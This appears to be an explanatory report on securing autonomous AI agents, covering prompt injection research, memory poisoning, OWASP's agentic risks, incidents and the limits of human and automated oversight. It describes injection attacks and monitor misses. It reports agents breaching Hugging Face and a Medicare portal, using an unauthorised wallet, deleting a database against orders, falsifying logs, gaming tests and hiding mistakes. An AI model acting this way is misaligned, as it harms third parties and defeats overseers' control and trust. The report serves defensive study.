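# Security challenges of autonomous AI agents: oversight, tool switching, memory poisoning and non-determinism

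## What is an autonomous AI agent, and how is it secured?

An autonomous AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. While a chatbot answers a question in words, an agent built on the same model can look up the answer in a company database, then write and send an email about it, and can work like this for hours unsupervised. Security problems arise because the agent can act and almost any text it reads can influence what it does.

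### The agent loop

Most agents run on the same basic cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the software around the model, first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read. In Codex, the context contains standing instructions, a description of each available tool (a function or service the agent can call) and the user's request. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. From highest to lowest, the roles are "system", "developer", "user" and "assistant".

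The harness sends this context to the model, which produces either a final answer or a tool call, a request to run one tool with particular arguments. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the context and sends the context back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

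Many tools come from outside the agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets servers describe tools to agents and lets agents call them, so a company can connect a payment service without writing custom code to link it to the agent. Codex confines commands from its own shell tool to a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network connections they can reach. Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, so those tools have to supply their own guardrails.

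A hypothetical purchasing agent at a manufacturing company has five tools, which let it read mail, search the web, look up an invoice, send mail and make a payment. It also has a memory store that keeps suppliers' bank details and usual contacts between sessions. A clerk asks it to pay the invoices due this week. The harness assembles a context from the company's instructions, the tool descriptions, the stored notes on suppliers and the clerk's request. The model proposes a call to read the mail, and the harness fetches the new messages and adds them to the context. One is a bill from a supplier of bolts, so the model proposes an invoice lookup, receives the amount, and then proposes a payment to the account in its notes. The context now contains text from the company, the clerk, the accounts system and an outsider, and the decision to pay draws on all of it.

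### How engineers secure ordinary programs

Much of the vocabulary of computer security goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which set out how a shared computer should control who may do what. It used the term "principal" for the entity to which a system grants permissions, and made the principal the unit of accountability. Authenticating a principal means verifying its identity, while authorising it means granting it access to something.

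The same paper gave design principles that engineers still use, and the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarize each in a line. Least privilege means giving a program only the powers its job needs. Fail-safe defaults mean the system refuses anything not expressly permitted, which is the idea behind an allow list. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object.

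The same measures apply to the purchasing agent. The company can give it a separate account so that its actions aren't recorded under the clerk's name. The invoice tool can read records but not edit them. An allow list can limit the agent to the five approved tools and its payments to approved suppliers. In the loop, the model only proposes a payment, so the harness can check the proposal against the company's rules before any money moves. Runtime enforcement means using software outside the model to check each tool call when the model makes it. A static policy, by contrast, is a set of permissions chosen before the agent runs and not reconsidered at each action.

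These measures still limit the damage an agent can do. But they were developed for programs whose behaviour a programmer had specified in advance, and four assumptions that follow from that do not hold for agents.

An access check determines whether an account may make a payment, but not whether the payment is sensible, because with an ordinary program a person has already decided that by writing the code or pressing the button. A purchasing agent chooses the payee, amount and timing itself, so it can make a payment that satisfies every rule but that nobody in the company wanted. Agents therefore need oversight, meaning ways for people, or systems acting for them, to see, approve, stop or reverse what an agent does.

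A static policy also depends on the tools staying as they were when it was written. An MCP server can change its tool list during a session, and the permissions may then no longer match what the agent can do.

An ordinary accounts program stores a supplier's details between sessions, but its code only looks them up as values. When an agent retrieves a note from its long-term memory, the note enters the context as text, which can steer the model. In an attack known as memory poisoning, an outsider gets a false note into that memory. The note can then affect a payment weeks later, in a session that contains no hostile email.

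The last assumption is that software that passes a test will behave the same way later. If an ordinary program handles an invoice correctly on Monday, an engineer can usually expect it to handle an identical invoice the same way on Tuesday. An agent may pay the invoice on one run and query it on the next. This is called non-determinism, which means that the same input can produce different outputs or actions, and it makes a successful test weaker evidence of what the agent will do later.

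### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Someone posing as the bolt supplier could send an email, written for the agent rather than the clerk, that asks for payment to a new account. If the model treats the request as an instruction, the email has worked as a prompt injection. The term refers to any text in material the agent reads that the model treats this way. The sender needs no password or access to the company's systems beyond the ability to email it.

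Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects a name or an address, and the database executes it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which stop the database from interpreting user input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no equivalent. A model processes instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens, the small pieces into which software divides text, and predicts the next token. He concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

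Role labels are the main attempt to supply the missing separation between instructions and data. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the model may use a tool's output as information but should not obey instructions in it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether the labels have that effect inside the model. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to recognise the role from the model's internal activity, so the classifiers could learn only from differences the labels caused. They then took users' messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. How the text sounded affected the classifiers' results far more than its label did. Across four open-weight models, the classifiers still gave the relabelled messages an average probability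 of 76% to 88% of being user text, and never more than 20% of being tool output.

The same confusion predicted when attacks would work. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to get an agent to leak a file while it summarised a web page, keeping the harmful command fixed and varying the text around it. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieved their goal in the test) was 2% where the model's internal activity least resembled its response to a user and 70% where it most did. The models whose internals they examined were fairly small, at 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the explanation might not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

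*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) compared how often commercial models carried out a harmful task when the user asked for it and when text inside a tool's output imitated the user's request. On office tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test environment for agents, GPT-5.4 complied with 49.8% of the users' requests and 47.8% of the imitations. For Claude Opus 5 the figures were 28.6% and 29.7%. Both models refused many of the tasks because they were harmful, but they complied with imitations about as often as with real requests. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished the two best, but still followed the imitations 63% as often as the real requests. On everyday tasks such as forwarding an email, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded 72.5% of the time.

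Edelman and colleagues also suggest why more training has not solved the problem. In ordinary conversations, a model can use any of several methods to identify the speaker correctly almost every time, so training does not force it to learn the one that would still work under attack. When they trained a small model to ignore one kind of misleading cue, it became more vulnerable to another. Similar training also failed to eliminate the vulnerability in a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B.

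Anthropic reports far better results for Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. These results need not contradict those of Edelman and colleagues, who built an attack around one weakness and let the attacker insert any text into a tool's output, without the filtering that a finished product might apply.

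An attack's chance of success also depends heavily on the setting and the attacker's persistence. VentureBeat reported on tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in which all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anyone can email the purchasing agent repeatedly. Newer models are much harder to fool with familiar attacks, but a company that lets one make payments still can't rely on it to keep instructions and data separate the way a database does.

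### The confused deputy

Injection is dangerous because the agent has powers that the sender of the email lacks. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this arrangement its name. It describes a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operating system allowed the compiler to write files in its home directory because it kept statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Since the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

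The compiler used its own right to access the billing file on behalf of a user who had no such right. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler holding authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, with no way to specify which it was using. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone induces to misuse its authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who lacked one for the billing file could not supply it.

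The purchasing agent is in the same position as the compiler. A supplier cannot move money out of the company's account, but the agent can, and the supplier can write to the agent. Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to the agent. Separate parts of the compiler wrote statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each, but a model generates a proposal to pay from its whole context, with no dependable record of whose words prompted it.

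For this reason David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do. They should assume that an attacker might gain control of every tool the agent has, and constrain those tools with ordinary, predictable code outside the model. David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between two software developers: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. This rule would make the purchasing agent much safer but nearly useless, because its job is to read suppliers' emails and pay them, and it would lose the ability to pay once it had read an email. If the remaining risk is too great, David C suggests, a language model may be the wrong tool.

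### Official advice and the OWASP list

Government agencies are similarly cautious. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. CISA wrote this guidance with the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for governments, critical infrastructure operators and companies, and deals mainly with agents built on language models. It covers outside attacks and harm that an agent's own behaviour may cause.

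ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They recommend starting small, extending an agent's freedom in stages, and prioritising containment and reversibility over efficiency. They also advise organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber security programmes, and to ask first whether a repetitive process needs an agent or could be eliminated.

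One of their scenarios closely resembles the purchasing agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to gain the agent's powers to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action appears under the agent's trusted identity. The scenario is hypothetical, but each step follows from a decision a busy organisation might well make.

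Taken literally, the advice rules out the purchasing agent as described, since payments are neither low-risk nor easy to reverse. The agent could still match invoices and prepare payments for a person to release. But the same agencies also set out controls for high-impact actions, including prior human approval, and say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. They have a practical reason to cover uses they discourage, because they say agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

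OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, released a broader catalogue in December 2025, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed, and the review board included members from the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The list therefore reflects a broad expert consensus, though neither announcement gives figures for how often each risk occurs. The descriptions below follow *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the project's leaders.

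| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | Closest of the four problems |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Text in an email or document turns the agent towards an attacker's aim | Oversight |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Oversight |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acquires more authority than its task needs | Oversight |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool or other outside component brings in hostile behaviour while the agent runs | Tool switching |
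| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | None directly |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False content in memory or context steers later behaviour | Memory poisoning |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents | None directly |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | None directly |
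| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent's account | Oversight |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose and may conceal it | Oversight |

Non-determinism does not have its own entry. Sotiropoulos places it among the general risks of generative AI, which agents inherit. The entries also overlap in practice. In the presentation's example for ASI09, an AI assistant tells a finance worker that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. But a poisoned memory entry has influenced that verification, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment.

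## Why do agents need oversight?

An AI purchasing agent can stay within its permissions and still pay a bill that the company meant to dispute. Oversight gives the company a chance to stop that payment or get the money back. Companies supervise human staff for similar reasons, but several features of agents make supervision both more necessary and harder.

### What makes agents hard to supervise

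The most obvious reason is speed. A clerk who pays invoices by hand leaves time for a colleague to notice a mistake, while an agent may finish the week's payments before anyone looks. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Reading the records afterwards was slow. The evaluation organisation METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to read. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators say they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

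Speed matters most when nobody can undo the action. An accountant can correct a wrong ledger entry the next morning, but the company may never recover a payment to a fraudster and cannot unsend an email containing a confidential price list. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies therefore advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by likelihood, potential impact and reversibility, and choose safeguards accordingly.

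People also leave much of what they want unsaid. The clerk who asks the agent to pay this week's invoices doesn't add that it should leave the supplier's credit terms alone. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require a restart. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list which actions are off-limits, so the agent must infer the limits from context. One experiment suggests that agents depend heavily on being told what they are allowed to do. When researchers removed an explicit statement of what the user had authorised, the rate of unrequested actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 0.0% to 17.1%, according to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

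Authority becomes harder to trace when one agent passes work to another. The purchasing agent might ask a second agent to check invoices and a third to schedule payments. If the clerk said to pay only for goods that had arrived, that condition can be lost, and the last agent receives only a request to pay. In the Hugging Face incident, some chains of work did not start with a person. One agent came to act as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of them. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

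An audit log, a record of actions kept for later inspection, should let an investigator reconstruct such a chain. Many logs record only the account that made a request. OpenAI had given its test agents a shared credential for an internal software store, so the credential could not show which agent had used it. Separate accounts would identify the agent but not the cause of its action. A payment log may show that the purchasing agent sent $8,000 to a new account without showing whether the clerk's request, a supplier's email or an old note in memory prompted the payment. Recording everything the agent read would help, but ASD's ACSC warns that the resulting logs are very large and often repetitive, which makes relevant entries hard to find.

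The agent must also be unable to change or delete the log. METR found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These were small tests, though METR could not rule out subtler falsifications. An agent's own account of its work is not a substitute for a log either. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that, during the training of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote summaries for their own later use that included instructions to hide mistakes from the user. ASD's ACSC recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

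### Honest error

When an agent does harm, the remedy depends on the cause. The agent may have made an honest mistake while trying to do its task, such as paying the same invoice twice. An outsider may have manipulated it, perhaps with a forged email. The agent may also have exceeded its instructions without being manipulated, for example by charging another department's card because the usual account was blocked.

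The best-known error of July 2025 involved Replit's agent, which builds software from a user's description. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to build an application and had told it not to make any changes, but it ran a command that erased the live database. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin discovered the loss while working with the agent. It told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded, so the damage was mostly lost time and trust. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

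The agent seems to have made an error by trying to repair a fault that did not exist, but it also broke an explicit order. The two sources of harm can therefore overlap. Denying the agent write access to the live database would have prevented it from erasing the data, whatever the reason.

Lemkin could notice the damage because his database was empty. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies harm that a successful result conceals. In one task, a user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and doesn't add them again if it runs twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the first file after copying it. The merged file was correct, but the first file no longer held the user's data.

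The researchers gave each of their 150 tasks two automatic tests, one for the result the user wanted and one for a particular kind of damage. Leading coding agents produced the right result 95% of the time on average, but did so without the damage only 37% of the time. These figures don't describe everyday coding, because the researchers had repeatedly adjusted ordinary tasks until an agent completed them harmfully, then selected from the cases where that worked. But they show why checking only the result is not enough. A clerk who confirms that the bolt supplier has been paid would not notice that the agent had also overwritten the supplier's payment history.

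### Manipulation by an outsider

In 2025 Aim Security demonstrated that prompt injection in a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and files, leak internal data. The employee did not need to open the email, and only had to ask Copilot an ordinary work question later. Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft, which took about five months to fix it and said that no customers were affected. An email could make the purchasing agent leak data in the same way.

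The manipulator may also be a member of staff. In a hypothetical case from ASD's ACSC, an agent that installs software updates has broad access to a company's computers. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its own permissions allow it to delete the logs, and the company loses the evidence it would need to investigate.

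### Exceeding instructions without an attacker

Most of what the public knows about agents exceeding their instructions comes from OpenAI, which set up a disclosure page after the Hugging Face break-in. By mid-October 2026, the page listed 19 incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most occurred in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

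One incident resembles a purchasing agent's work. On 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed to make a payment to complete a test. It found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to pay. The question of permission came up more than once in the model's written reasoning, which concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because the wallet details were public. OpenAI discovered the payment in September. A check on whether the payment went through would not have revealed the problem.

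A week earlier, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine in an internal test. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent breached a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the site had refused it some information. It retrieved non-public material, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

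OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach caused more anger than the data involved. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, during a review of "billions" of test and training runs. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing an inbox meant for public tip-offs, and staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. The government had not detected the breach itself. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in remarks quoted by Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but the government still had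 to pay for a forensic investigation and a taskforce.

The Hugging Face break-in was much more serious. OpenAI had asked agents to complete ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and some of the tasks were impossible. The agents exploited weaknesses in shared software to get past the controls that isolated them, and then attacked Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could pass tasks they could not solve. Many of the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

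The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines or processes, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research infrastructure and stopped all work with the model mainly responsible. METR's investigation alone took six days on site and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, contained it, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and its staff connected the alert to the intrusion the next day.

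OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents, even though it could see part of what they were doing. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents probing the research network. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders shut down the internal software store after finding that agents had taken it over. Testing resumed two days later, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' communications.

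OpenAI had switched off some of these agents' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it never intended to release the model that led the attack. It also believes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a commercial purchasing agent would do something similar. They are better evidence about detection, because a leading AI company took weeks or months to find serious misconduct by agents running on its own computers.

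### How often agents exceed their authority

A list of incidents cannot give a rate, because it doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong. It also depends on what a company finds and chooses to publish, so a company with a long list may simply have looked harder than one with none. According to IT-Online, OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms and surprising findings, so a common problem may appear only once. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* states that OpenAI did not disclose a case in which its agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, because the behaviour resembled cases it had already shared.

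IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI used a system to monitor its internal coding agents for five months. Across tens of millions of runs, about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity and none reached the highest level. There was at most about one alert for every 10,000 runs, and many came from staff deliberately testing the system. But the figure covers only what the monitor recognised, in one kind of work at one company. The company released the figure in March 2026, before most of the incidents on OpenAI's list.

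Controlled tests produce much higher rates. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 286 tasks in areas such as office work, finance and travel. For each task, they specified in advance what counted as completing it and which actions the user had not authorised. The agent could always complete the task without taking an unauthorised action, but the software did not block such actions. In one task, the user wanted help with a programming error and let the agent consult a forum, but not post there. The agent found the correct fix but also published the user's sensitive code in a reply.

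Zhang and colleagues tested four models across 6,864 runs and found that agents took an unauthorised action 19.2% of the time. Ordinary pressures in the task led to violations more often (23.5%) than malicious instructions did (17.6%), so a company that defends only against attackers would miss much of the problem. They built the tasks from 44 real cases in which agents had overstepped, so the results show how agents behave in situations already known to cause trouble. The rate for a working purchasing agent could be far lower, but nobody can establish it from public incidents.

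### Would a reliable model still need oversight?

Agents would still need oversight if these failures became rare, though less of it. Much of supervision is looking for mistakes, and a company whose agent matches invoices almost perfectly has little reason to recheck every match. But an agent that makes 100,000 payments a year and gets one in 10,000 wrong will still make ten bad payments, and someone has to find them.

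Better models may not automatically stay within their authority. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the rate of unauthorised actions ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and its setup, so improvement is possible. But giving models more time to reason left the overall rate almost unchanged, at 19.3% with low effort and 19.1% with high effort.

More fundamentally, an agent can be right about an action without being entitled to take it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete or archive. The agent deletes some and archives others without asking. It chooses well, and the user loses nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions, so the decision was still hers. Or suppose the bolt supplier delivers late and the contract lets the company withhold a tenth of the price. The purchasing agent might correctly predict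 that paying in full would preserve a valuable relationship, but a manager must still decide whether to give up the company's claim, however accurate that prediction is.

The company could grant the power in advance, for instance by letting the agent settle any dispute worth less than $500. This is sensible for routine matters and removes the need to approve each payment. But someone must still choose the limit, review how the agent uses the power, and withdraw it when circumstances change. If the agent is reliable, the company can set a higher limit and review the agent less often, but it still needs to do those reviews.

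Someone also has to answer for what the agent does. Saltzer and Schroeder made the principal the unit of accountability, but an agent's account identifies only a program, which cannot compensate a supplier or face a court. After the Medicare breach, Australian officials were considering whether anyone had committed a crime. IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that their taskforce would also examine whether existing law was fit for such cases. Proof that the agent rarely misbehaved would not have answered either question.

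ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to set out in policy beforehand who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. For the purchasing agent, that might be a named finance manager. The manager would need a trustworthy record of the agent's payments and the power to halt them, since it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for payments they could not see or stop.

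## How well can people and monitors oversee agents?

The finance manager responsible for the purchasing agent can intervene before it makes a payment, while it is working, or after the payment has gone through. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend making intervention possible at all three points. The manager sees different information at each point and can still miss some harm.

### Before, during and after an action

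The harness can hold a proposed tool call until a person approves or rejects it. Rejecting a harmful call prevents the harm completely. But the reviewer sees only one step, such as a request to pay $8,000 to a supplier, and an account number from a forged email looks like any other. An attacker can also split a fraud into two steps that each look harmless, such as a change to the supplier's bank details on Monday and a routine payment on Thursday.

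The request may not show what the action will do, either. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard command that coding agents use to clear out old files and rebuild a program. The command deletes only temporary files in one project, but deletes the program's source code in another project with a different build file. A person who reads only the command cannot tell which will happen.

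During a task, the overseer can watch a trace, a running list of the agent's steps, and interrupt. The manager might notice the agent looking up suppliers nobody had mentioned, which a single approval request would not reveal. But an interruption can't take back a payment the agent has already made. It can also come at the wrong moment, such as after the agent has marked an invoice as paid but before it has sent the money, which leaves the supplier unpaid and the records wrong.

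An auditor works from the full record afterwards, and can find patterns such as ten payments just below the approval limit. By then the harm has happened, and some of it can't be reversed, such as an agent sending out a password. Wu and colleagues tested a system that let a coding agent run commands and then showed it a summary of the changed files, so that it could undo any damage. Of 102 tasks with hidden damage, 35.3% still ended in harm, compared with 7.8% under their system, which checked each command's effects before making them permanent. A person might have undone more of the damage than the agent did.

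### How carefully people review

Approval prompts help only if people read them. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so high acceptance doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they may pay more attention to a plan than to a single command. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers already oversee agents this way, by restricting them in advance and working out plans with them.

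Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than trust. A system that uses past approvals to decide which prompts to skip could therefore learn to skip those that users approved without paying attention.

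Many people eventually stop answering approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but users don't always interrupt for safety reasons. They most often did so to supply technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and in another 17% of cases because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

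*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned prompts off by switching on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

Reviewers who keep checking may still become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The agents' code may also have improved over that time, so these figures alone cannot establish that the reviewers were fatigued.

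Controlled experiments can separate the two explanations, because the researchers know which actions are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, it replaced an ordinary permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a manager protecting the company's money might do better.

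In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent, which sometimes produced faulty code that still passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers whether they are sure offers little protection.

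Knowledge of the work helped more than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, while people who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. For the purchasing agent, this suggests choosing an approver who knows the suppliers. An obvious failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults right after a task that visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when a task without faults came in between. These samples are too small to give reliable rates.

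*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. In one session, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, a moderate benefit could have gone undetected.

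Prompts are still worth improving. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that they show whether the user can undo the action. A payment prompt could also show whether the company has paid the account before, based on the bank's records rather than the agent's description.

### How well automated monitors do

A company can also have a second model review the agent's actions. Anthropic does this in Claude Code's auto mode, which it made the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. The agent can use read-only tools and make edits inside the user's project without review. For most other actions, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then allows or blocks the call. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations or tool results, so neither the agent's arguments nor hostile text on a web page can influence it directly.

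The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to a person.

A monitor can err by blocking a harmless action (a false positive) or by letting a harmful one through (a false negative). Before releasing auto mode, Anthropic measured both kinds of error using its employees' normal work, a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and artificial attempts to steal data.

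| Anthropic's classifier | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Unwanted actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 artificial attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step makes the system much less annoying but lets more harmful actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A clerk's request to "sort out the bolt supplier's account" could cause the same mistake, because it's unclear whether it authorises a payment. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be well above or below it.

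Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its 1,053 testers, and its performance did not decline over a session. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a separate test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

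These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and they mostly compare auto mode with hurried approval. Anthropic says switching to auto mode is arguably worse for someone who reads every request carefully. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Wu and colleagues tested harder cases, in which a harmless-looking command ran a program that secretly deleted or overwrote files. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, though they used an OpenAI model as the classifier and so weren't testing the product Anthropic ships. The main cause was a lack of information. Harm fell to 6.9% when they kept the same agent and classifier model but first ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and reported what changed. This system also blocked only 2.0% of matching tasks with a harmless program. A company can't test a real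 bank transfer this way, but its software could show how a payment would change the supplier's balance.

### Why most alarms can be false

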